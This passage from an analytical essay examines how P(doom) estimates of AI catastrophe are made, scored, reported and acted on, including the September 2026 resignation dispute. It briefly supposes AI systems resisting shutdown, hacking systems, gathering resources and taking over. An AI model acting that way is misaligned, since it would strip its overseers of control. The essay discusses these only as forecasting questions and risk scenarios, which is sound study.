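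AIRO's forecasts of smaller disasters cover epidemics, cyberattacks and incidents in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions. An event can qualify through deaths, illness or economic damage, and one threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion. That treats one death as equal to $2.2 million, much more than the $100,000 implied by the Delphi study and much less than LEAP's $2 billion. A large cyberattack could pass this threshold without killing anyone, so these forecasts are more informative about social disruption than the headline 6% is.

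The models also forecast separately whether AI will lead to human disempowerment. This question is better for estimating loss of control than the one behind the 6%, which excludes any takeover that nearly everyone survives.

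## Testing whether an estimate deserves trust

Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction the way they can check a weather forecaster, by counting how often it rained on days given a 70% chance of rain. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base decisions on such numbers.

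Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a one-off event can have a probability, but they argue that a government needs to justify basing policy on P(doom) estimates. A government that stops companies from releasing open AI models burdens people who may not share its fears, so it owes them a reason. Past cases, a theory or a forecaster's good track record could provide one, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three are missing. They don't object to these forecasts as academic work or in a company's private planning.

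### Past cases and theories

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%. A reference class is harder to choose in politics. A forecaster asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

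Forecasters have tried to estimate the risk from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these indicates how likely people are to build superintelligence or to lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. No one has seen an asteroid end civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin farming worldwide. There is no equivalent theory for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but even a correct estimate would not show whether people could control the result. Carlsmith's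 six steps are structured like a theory, but each input is still a judgement.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by an employee of Metaculus, points out that nuclear escalation has no good reference class either. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, but governments still have to judge whether a particular move would make a second nuclear war more likely. This is a good argument for making such judgements, but it doesn't show that they are accurate.

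Forecasters have more evidence for estimating social disruption than for estimating an AI takeover, because they can count past breakdowns and extrapolate from small cases to large ones. This method works for asteroids because large rocks obey the same physics as small ones. But past recoveries may be a poor guide once machines do most of the work, so forecasters have no better reference class for the chance that a disruption becomes permanent than for an AI takeover.

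### Scoring forecasts of rare events

A forecaster with no theory could still earn trust by being right often. One way to measure this is the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores ln 1 = 0, and worse forecasts score lower. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it stays dry.

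Now take an event whose true probability is 0.5%, and two forecasters, F and G. F gives the right number and G gives double.

| | Event doesn't happen | Event happens | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| F says 0.5% | −0.0050 | −5.30 | −0.0315 |
| G says 1% | −0.0101 | −4.61 | −0.0330 |

F's average is better by only about 0.0015, even though G's estimate doubles the risk. One unlucky event carries a penalty thousands of times as large for either of them.

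Narayanan and Kapoor build a thought experiment on this weakness. F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the truth. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events. To have a 95% chance that F's score comes out ahead, an evaluator would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each. The calculation goes roughly like this:

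1. G's minimum matters only for events with a true probability below 1%, which are 1% of all events.
2. On those events F's average advantage is about 0.0025, so over all events it is 0.000025.
3. Luck gives individual scores a variance of about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a typical error of √(0.1/N).
4. That error shrinks to 0.000025 only when N = 0.1 ÷ 0.000025², or 160 million.

Being 95% sure takes several times more. Under the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the number is about a trillion.

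Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks. The number of forecasts needed is so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so luck on ordinary questions hides the difference between them. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough.

An evaluator can also test G's calibration directly by collecting 2,000 events to which G gave a 1% chance. If G is right, about 20 should happen, but only about 10 will. If G were right, a count that low would occur by luck only about 1% of the time. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none happened, that would be fairly strong evidence against the 1%, since the probability of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

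It is harder to find 300 events that are enough like an AI takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who predicts that aliens will land within a year. Nobody would believe the prediction, because skill at forecasting elections has no bearing on aliens. Similarly, a forecaster whose 1% estimates about coups and epidemics prove accurate may have no skill at estimating the chance that machines will seize power.

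The early steps towards catastrophic social disruption happen often enough that forecasts of them can be scored. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 20 countries a 10% chance per year of an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off the power for a day. The forecaster should then expect about ten such attacks in five years. If none happened, the forecaster was almost certainly too pessimistic, provided the attacks would have been largely independent of one another. The score would still be little help in judging the forecaster's estimate for a year-long breakdown across a continent.

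### Reasons to expect inflated figures

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the errors to make estimates mostly too high. Many people become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. In the AI safety community, a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment. The forecasting and effective altruism communities overlap, so people who already worry about AI may be more likely to take up forecasting. A few elections would expose a bias shared by election forecasters, but extinction forecasts have no results to check them against.

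The argument fits the median of 25% at the effective altruism event in February 2026. It fits superforecasters less well, since their median for extinction in the 2022 tournament was only 0.4%. Selection could also lower the average among AI researchers, if the people most frightened by the technology refuse to work on it. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to restrict what others do. That view concerns who should have to justify a policy, so it has no bearing on the size of the risk.

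Narayanan and Kapoor's other reason is that someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later success can offset. They infer that an unsure forecaster should report a number near the top of their range. In a footnote, they give the more exact rule, which is to report the mean.

Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that a risk is 0.01% and 10% confident that it is 10%. The median is 0.01%, but the mean is about 1%, a hundred times higher. The score rewards an answer of about 1%, which is the chance of the event given everything the forecaster knows. The penalty discourages careless answers of zero without giving forecasters a reason to exaggerate beyond the mean.

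Prizes in the 2022 tournament could not wait until 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, this method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if it is used again for AI, forecasters can score well by starting from the tournament's medians, which are now public, and adjusting them slightly, so later panels could agree more closely without having learned anything.

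### Decisions without a stated number

In his 2023 essay *p(doom)*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejects the argument that nobody should worry about a danger nobody can estimate: "Just because we can’t estimate something well doesn’t mean it can’t kill us." Governments take precautions against the risk from synthetic biology, although nobody can put a precise number on that either. Marcus found literal extinction hard to imagine, and thought a disaster that killed at least 1% of humanity was much more likely.

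Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help whether the risk is large or negligible, rather than inferring that AI is safe. But they also reject restrictions on AI development and say these would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgement about an event they consider impossible to forecast. A reader made this objection in a comment on their essay and added that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

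A decision can depend on a probability even when nobody states one. Suppose a government refuses to spend $1 billion on a measure that would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. In purely monetary terms, the refusal makes sense only if the government believes the chance of disaster is below 0.02%. Officials who call the risk "speculative" have acted as though they believed the chance was that low, but nobody could challenge the estimate because they never stated it.

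Words are also vague. Alexander notes in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that people are "very unlikely" to reach either Pluto by 2050 or the Andromeda galaxy, although reaching Andromeda would require overturning known physics. Numbers separate the two cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor answer that policymakers turn them back into vague feelings. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described her P(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a number about a thousand times smaller.

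Stated numbers have another advantage, which is that people can check them against each other without waiting for the event. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* imagines someone who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate to one in a thousand if it happened. The post offers this as a reasonable set of beliefs, but the three numbers contradict each other:

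P(catastrophe) ≥ P(attack) × P(catastrophe, given attack) = 1% × 0.1% = 0.001%.

That is one in 100,000, ten times what the person claimed, so at least one of the three numbers has to change. The check can't show which one, and consistent estimates can still be badly wrong, but it can reveal a figure that someone chose without thinking about what would change their mind.

### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) turned this kind of check into a method. A conditional tree starts with a question that nobody can settle soon and adds earlier events that would raise or lower a forecaster's estimate. The paper's main question was whether AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100.

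The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates, and turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then gave the probability of each event and said how their estimate of the chance of extinction would change if the event happened and if it didn't.

A useful question has a realistic chance of changing someone's mind. Suppose a woman puts extinction at 5%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that an AI system will resist being shut down by 2030. If it does, she will raise her estimate to 13%, and if not, she will lower it to 3%. These numbers are consistent, since 20% × 13% + 80% × 3% = 5%. On average, she expects her estimate to move by 20% × 8 + 80% × 2, or 3.2 percentage points. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening would move it by less than a tenth of a point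 on average.

McCaslin and colleagues compared their questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, using a scale where 100% is the most information any question could provide.

| Question | Score among superforecasters |
|---|---|
| Will AI cause deaths on a large scale, with an ineffective response? | 6.34% |
| Will AI systems take away basic freedoms from many people in a country? | 3.55% |
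| Will developers have to disable an AI that seeks power? | 1.59% |
| Best of the popular platform questions (on the success of a major alignment project) | 0.28% |

Among questions with answers due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Most of the popular questions were about how fast AI would improve or how it would affect politics and the economy, and fewer were about harm or alignment.

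The top two events in the table would themselves be severe social disruptions. For example, the question about freedoms covers AI systems that stop at least 5% of a country's citizens from voting in a national election or freeze the assets of at least 1% of its population for over a year. So for these superforecasters, disruption would be some of the best available evidence about extinction. Experts gave more weight to whether alignment had succeeded, as the concerned group did in the adversarial collaboration.

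The third event may already be close. It happens if developers spend more than $5 million disabling an AI that has, for instance, hacked other systems or gathered resources. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved hacking, but it would count only if stopping the agents cost that much.

Even the best question on the list would reveal only about 6% of what there is to know. The sample was also tiny, with eight people making difficult conditional forecasts very quickly. The larger limitation is that results can test only part of a tree. If the woman's AI system resists a shutdown in 2029, her 20% will look reasonable, but nobody will be able to check whether 13% is the right estimate of extinction afterwards. Someone who raises their estimate from 5% to 6% on the same news will have just as good a record.

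### Track records on AI progress

Forecasters do have a track record on the pace of AI progress, and most have underestimated it. Todd compared recent forecasts with the results.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
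| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

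Todd had given the last event only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. The leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, anyone who expected it in six to 18 months would have forecast well.

Some forecasts were close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 points above the forecast.

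The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall on the 38 of 172 questions resolved by mid-2025. Those questions covered subjects from nuclear weapons to renewable energy and AI. On AI progress, superforecasters have since done worse than experts. These results weaken the common advice, shared by Narayanan and Kapoor, that anyone who uses the tournament's estimates at all should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts' because trained forecasters usually outperform specialists.

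A test of mathematical ability doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates of danger are right. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already thought there was a 90% chance that AI would outdo human thinking by 2100. If all of their 0.12% risk depends on such AI, making its arrival certain raises the figure only to 0.13%. Earlier arrival would add more, but their estimate is low mainly because they expect people to stay in charge of the machines, and the test doesn't measure whether people will.

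Forecasts of AI's social effects seem to have been more accurate than forecasts of its abilities. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Someone who raised their forecast of mass unemployment because people had badly underestimated AI's abilities would have done worse than someone who left it unchanged.

In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds a similar split between technical and social forecasts in the work of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the most successful AI forecasters. His 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, correctly described chatbots developing into agents and roughly predicted the size of the largest training runs. Its forecasts about politics and culture mostly failed. AI propaganda grew less than Kokotajlo had feared, and the internet didn't divide into separate ideological networks.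 *AI 2027*, a later scenario he wrote with others, has also been roughly right about technology. It predicted that China would merge its AI efforts by mid-2026, but Chinese AI companies still compete with one another.

Disruption estimates are therefore easier to test than loss-of-control estimates, but they may not be more likely to pass. Disruption depends heavily on how voters, governments and companies react, and forecasters with the best records on technical questions have been poor at predicting those reactions. Loss-of-control estimates depend on some of the same reactions, such as whether governments slow development after a warning.

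### Whether AI forecasters' skill carries over

AIRO's credibility rests mainly on how AI models compare with superforecasters on short-range questions, and some superforecasters think the comparison makes the models look better than they are. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the human scores come from a single session in 2024 and that many of the questions concern subjects with plenty of data, such as weather and share prices. Such questions are the least similar to those about AI catastrophe.

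In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) raises a worry about AI models similar to Nardo's about human forecasters. He accepts that the models are very good, but lists kinds of question on which nobody has yet shown this. One is the conditional question, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a certain party wins an election. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI models did much worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts told Alexander that the models were improving but probably still behind top superforecasters. AIRO's forecasts of how risk would change with faster AI progress are also conditional.

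Causal questions are harder still. A government wants to know whether restricting AI would *reduce* the risk, but a conditional forecast gives only how likely a catastrophe is in futures where restrictions exist. These can differ sharply, as in this invented example:

| | Chance of this situation | Government restricts AI | Catastrophe with restrictions | Catastrophe without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
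| AI looks dangerous | 50% | 80% | 10% | 20% |
| AI looks safe | 50% | 10% | 0.5% | 1% |

Restrictions halve the risk in both situations. Yet the chance of catastrophe is 8.9% with restrictions and 4.5% without them, because governments mostly act when AI already looks dangerous. A careless reader would conclude that restrictions double the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing whether AI models can avoid this mistake by having them forecast games of *Freeciv*, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see its effect.

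Forecasters have also predicted AI progress poorly. Alexander reports that in early summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem during the year, and it did so in September. A single miss proves little, since one in twenty events with a 5% forecast should happen, but this one follows several years of errors in the same direction.

Agreement between language models cannot replace a record of accurate forecasts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10% (2026)* asked 241 models the AI Impacts question about extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers. The models gave loss of control as the main cause in 88% of answers and almost never gave deliberate misuse. Newer models'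 estimates were closer together, but no higher or lower on average. The models may agree because they are repeating a familiar figure from their training text.

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a way to test AI forecasters before anyone relies on them. The forecasters would get access to AI companies' code and research notes. They would forecast disasters, such as an AI-assisted biological attack that kills a million people, alongside much more frequent events, such as release dates, the test scores of unreleased models and security failures that fall short of disaster. If they failed on the frequent events, regulators would have good reason to ignore their disaster forecasts. Even if they succeeded, regulators would still have to decide how far skill at predicting security failures extends to predicting a pandemic or a takeover.

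## Reporting an estimate and acting on it

Most people come across P(doom) in the news, as a percentage without the definitions and reasoning behind it. In September 2026, one such estimate spread around the world within days and started a dispute about whether researchers should publish them.

### The September 2026 dispute

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought researchers saw the dangers clearly but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make this decision alone.

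Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but the passages that newspapers quoted contain no percentage. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, gave one when he publicly backed Coxon: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

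Other researchers gave their own estimates over the following weeks.

| Who and when | Estimate | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, September | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 9 September | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Ten years, in the claim he was asked about |
| Alex Turner, 14 September | About one in three | AI takeover | None |
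| Neel Nanda, 29 September | At least 10% | Human extinction | None |
| Hinton, October | 10–20% | Human extinction | The next few decades |
| Turner, 23 October | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |

Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, called his estimate "ridiculously high" in a video for the nonprofit Palisade Research, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. His estimate looks the same as Hubinger's but is a weaker claim because it has no deadline.

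Alex Turner, who used to work at DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity by 2036 at one in three, and gave the same chance that AI ever takes over. EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reports both estimates and his description of the one in three as an intuitive judgement. Both could be literally correct if nearly every takeover would happen soon and kill everyone, or if people might also misuse AI to kill humanity without a takeover. More likely, Turner had one rough level of worry and used the same number for whichever event he was discussing.

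Hubinger's statement was fairly exact, but others changed its details when they repeated it. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) moved the deadline from 2036 to 2030, which more than doubles the implied risk per year. She may have confused Hubinger's deadline with Coxon's "end of the decade". In *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, Maxwell (2026) added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *“AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), attributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon.

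A British MP made a similar mistake. The day before Coxon resigned, Alex Sobel introduced a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. According to UnHerd (2026), he claimed that the heads of AI companies put the chance that it "ends all human life" at 10–25%. That range matches Dario Amodei's estimate, which was not specifically about extinction.

### Should insiders publish a number?

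The evidence that Hubinger's post was fear marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation is weak, though many people took it for that or for a blunder. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, points out that people in the field have been writing about this danger since the mid-2000s, long before the flotation. Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, but he publicly said the company had no plan for its most dangerous product, which makes marketing an unlikely motive.

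People can give sincere estimates and still be wrong, and the more serious objections are about what the percentage implies. Shendruk calls P(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". An estimate like Hubinger's has no method to inspect, so the public has to rely on his reputation.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when Hubinger, the head of alignment science, says "10%", listeners assume it is an expert's finding. But Hubinger graduated from college in 2019, and Gold, like Narayanan and Kapoor, finds no evidence behind the number. Gold accepts that subjective probabilities help technical people compare and update their beliefs, but he wants researchers speaking in public to explain what could go wrong and leave the number out.

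Hinton calls such numbers a "gut feeling", as Axios reported, and he told the BBC that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate, but he still gives them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number came from neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports that he drew a comparison with cars, saying nobody would get into one with a 10% chance of rolling over.

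Axios notes that inside an AI laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while the public hears something like Boeing's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. In either case, a passenger has good reason not to fly. If the 10% reflects ignorance rather than known faults, delaying the flight to inspect the aircraft is also more useful.

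Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asks what such forecasts are meant to achieve. He notes that people make predictions as small talk, to get attention or to build a reputation, and only sometimes to make better decisions. He worries that AI companies' predictions distract people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Shendruk similarly worries about people being distracted from the harm AI already does, such as fraud with faked videos. But Axios points out that Americans were turning against AI over jobs, power bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream topic, so people can evidently worry about both AI's present harms and extinction.

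Even an accurate forecast can be useless for a decision. Harford retells a story about a large maker of mainframes whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power in the 1980s and 1990s. They didn't consider whether customers would buy that power as mainframes or as laptops and game consoles. An accurate P(doom) could be useless in the same way if it didn't indicate which catastrophe to prepare for.

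The main argument for publishing is that silence would mislead the public more. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose measured words for the press and express fear in private. If he is right, the public will underestimate how worried the experts are. Geoffrey Irving told Reuters, "It's on me and the rest of the field to be direct." Anthropic planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and there seems to be little reason to give that warning only to investors.

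A percentage adds information even if, as Gold could reply, researchers can be direct without one. Someone might write "AI could kill all humans" whether they thought the chance was 0.1% or 50%, and those chances call for very different responses. Hubinger's number is good evidence of how worried he is, but much weaker evidence of how large the risk is. He said that it was a personal judgement, which helps listeners distinguish his worry from the size of the risk.

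### The case for dropping the term

Isaac King advised dropping the term well before this dispute. In his post *Stop talking about p(doom)*, which he labelled "complete speculation", he makes three complaints.

**Ambiguity.** P(doom) can refer to different events, deadlines and conditions, so one person may be arguing about whether language models can become generally intelligent while another is arguing about alignment. In one commenter's example, Alice says her P(doom) is 90%, meaning that people will probably lose power to AI, and Bob says his is 5%, meaning that AI will probably not kill everyone. Bob also thinks people are 95% likely to lose power, but he accepts this for the sake of progress. Alice wrongly concludes from his 5% that he expects people to stay in charge. They therefore miss that they agree about the likely outcome, and they never discuss their real disagreement, which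 is whether progress is worth the loss of power.

**Persuasion.** Explicit probabilities seem strange to most people, and so does the claim that AI could kill everyone. King thought that combining them would lead listeners to reject both. He noted that campaigners had convinced the world of the dangers of climate change and nuclear war without centring their argument on probabilities. The events of September 2026 are mixed evidence, because Hubinger's percentage and Coxon's warning, which didn't include one, both drew enormous attention.

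King called "P(doom)" a shibboleth, a word that shows which group a speaker belongs to. People worried about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses it, and their opponents use it to mock "doomers". Some people also give a high number to fit in. King mentions a joke that anyone whose number is too low can no longer join the effective altruists' "cuddle pile". If people choose their numbers partly to please their friends, the numbers are worse evidence about AI. One commenter doubted that changing the vocabulary would help, because the belief that AI may well kill everyone identifies members of the group far more clearly than the term does.

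Another complaint, from a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of King's post, is that a bare P(doom) is not conditional on anything people might do, so it can make the outcome seem fixed. The commenter thought the risk could be much lower with effective global regulation than without it. Turner likewise said of his one-in-three estimate, "It depends on what we do next."

There is also a good case for keeping a rough common measure. Without numbers, people tend to argue about whether AI will or won't kill everyone. Another commenter, recalling a conversation with the AI safety communicator Rob Miles, said that arguing over a range of probabilities is a great improvement. Numbers also let people see when someone changes their mind and compare the danger with the cost of a remedy. King's preferred phrases, such as "It's risky", don't allow this. A commenter warned that opponents will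 reply that every technology is risky, and that this is hard to answer without talking about probabilities.

An estimate of P(doom) can be useful even if it is very imprecise. A critic of P(doom) argued that an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, so any number covers everything from zero to certainty. But the error should apply to the odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying or dividing those odds by ten gives a range from about 1% to 53%. That range is very wide, but it excludes both a one-in-a-million risk and near-certain doom.

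King's complaint about ambiguity applies to the term "P(doom)" when it is used without explanation, not to probabilities themselves, and he recommends describing the exact event to listeners who understand probability. Giving one number for a world with strong regulation and another for a world without it would answer the complaint about fatalism. King's advice to use plain language with everyone else is sensible for a short conversation, but a government deciding how much to spend needs the numbers.

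### One estimate, two sets of priorities

A warning that doesn't separate the dangers gives people little idea of what to do. Forlini (2026) made this complaint in Fortune about Coxon's post, and it applies equally to a percentage given on its own.

Suppose Ana and Ben both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 10%, and both count severe social breakdown as a catastrophe. Ana assigns 8 of her 10 percentage points to loss of control, and Ben assigns 8 of his to misuse and upheaval. A government can afford one of two programmes:

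- **Slowdown.** Leading companies slow their largest training runs while researchers work on alignment and on ways to shut down an AI that escapes. Turner proposed a slowdown like this, which would leave small companies free to continue. Suppose it halves the risk of losing control. It also gives society more time to adapt, so suppose it cuts the other risks by a quarter.
- **Preparedness.** The government screens orders for dangerous genetic material, stockpiles vaccines, strengthens power grids and pays people who lose their jobs. Suppose this halves the risk from misuse and upheaval and does nothing about loss of control.

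| | Slowdown removes | Preparedness removes |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (8 points loss of control, 2 points other) | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 points | 1 point |
| Ben (2 points loss of control, 8 points other) | 1 + 2 = 3 points | 4 points |

Ana should favour the slowdown and Ben should favour preparedness. If the slowdown costs three times as much, Ana still gets more from it per dollar, while Ben's preference for preparedness becomes much stronger. An official who knows only that both say 10% can't predict that they will disagree.

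Some measures would appeal to both Ana and Ben, such as better security against theft of AI models, since a stolen model could escape control or help a terrorist. Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. An AI that does exactly what its user wants would reassure Ana but worry Ben if the user might be a criminal. Ben might want the police to give AI systems wide powers to stop attacks, but Ana would object that those powers would be hard to take back.

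The two also differ on how long it is safe to wait. If a cyberattack blacks out a city, the government can learn from it and protect other cities. Hinton has said that people would get no second chance after an AI takeover, so the measures Ana wants have to be working before one happens.

### Why extinction can justify larger costs

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones studied how much growth people should give up to avoid extinction. In his simplest example, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a small chance of killing everyone. People can stop using AI at any time, keep their gains and face no further risk.

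One more year of AI raises consumption by 10% for good, but it also risks everything people have, including the years they have left to live. Let δ be the yearly chance of extinction, and let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

10% > δ × v.

In the United States, v is about 6. A common estimate values a life at $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, which is about six times what an average person consumes in a year. If δ is 2%, then δ × v is 12%, and people should never start using the AI, even though it would double their consumption about every seven years.

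If δ is 1%, then δ × v is 6%, so they should start. But as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. They should stop when v reaches 10. How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| Value of extra consumption (δ = 1%) | When to stop | Consumption by then | Chance of extinction by then |
|---|---|---|---|
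| Each doubling is worth as much as the last | After 40 years | 55 times as high | 33% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the last | After 4.5 years | 1.6 times as high | 4% |

People in the second row give up almost all the growth that people in the first row get, to avoid a risk of only 1% a year. Hubinger's minimum of 10% over ten years also averages about 1% a year. At that level of risk, how much growth people would give up depends heavily on how much they value becoming very rich. Jones also considered AI that cures diseases. People would then accept a much higher risk of extinction, because the AI might save them from dying of something else.

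Recoverable harm gives a very different result because people keep most of what they would lose in extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, someone with 40 years left would lose 240 years' worth of consumption by dying. If a disruption instead cut consumption by a fifth for five years and killed 1% of the population, the average person would lose one year's worth through poverty and 2.4 years' worth (1% of 240) through the risk of death.

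| Event | Loss if it happens | Cost of a 2% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 240 years' consumption | 4.8 years' consumption |
| Disruption, then recovery | 3.4 years' consumption | 0.07 years' consumption |

A year of AI growth gives the same person 10% more consumption for 40 years, which is worth 4 years' consumption. That is less than the cost of a 2% risk of extinction but almost sixty times the cost of a 2% risk of the disruption. Removing a 2% risk of the disruption is still worth up to about 7% of one year's consumption, which justifies a good deal of spending on prevention but not giving up the technology. These figures are averages, though, and workers who lose their jobs may get little of the growth.

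In the earlier example, this strengthens Ana's case for a costly slowdown if she expects a loss of control to kill everyone. It applies to Ben only as far as he thinks the upheaval would be permanent. Disempowerment is harder to assess because people would still be alive and might be comfortable. How bad it would be depends on how much they value deciding their own future, which Jones's calculation doesn't measure.

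### A reporting form

A short form with six entries would have prevented most of the confusion in September 2026. For Hubinger's statement it looks like this:

| Entry | What Hubinger stated | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Event | AI kills all humans | Whether deaths from misuse count |
| Deadline | Within ten years, so by September 2036 | Nothing |
| Conditions | None | **GAP:** how likely he thinks superintelligence is by then, and what safeguards or slowdown he expects |
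| Share due to loss of control | None, though his main worry is superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself | **GAP:** a percentage |
| Range | More than 10% | **GAP:** a best guess and an upper limit. The statement fits both 11% and 90% |
| Basis | Personal judgement | **GAP:** his main reasons for the number, and whether he adjusted it for other people's opinions |
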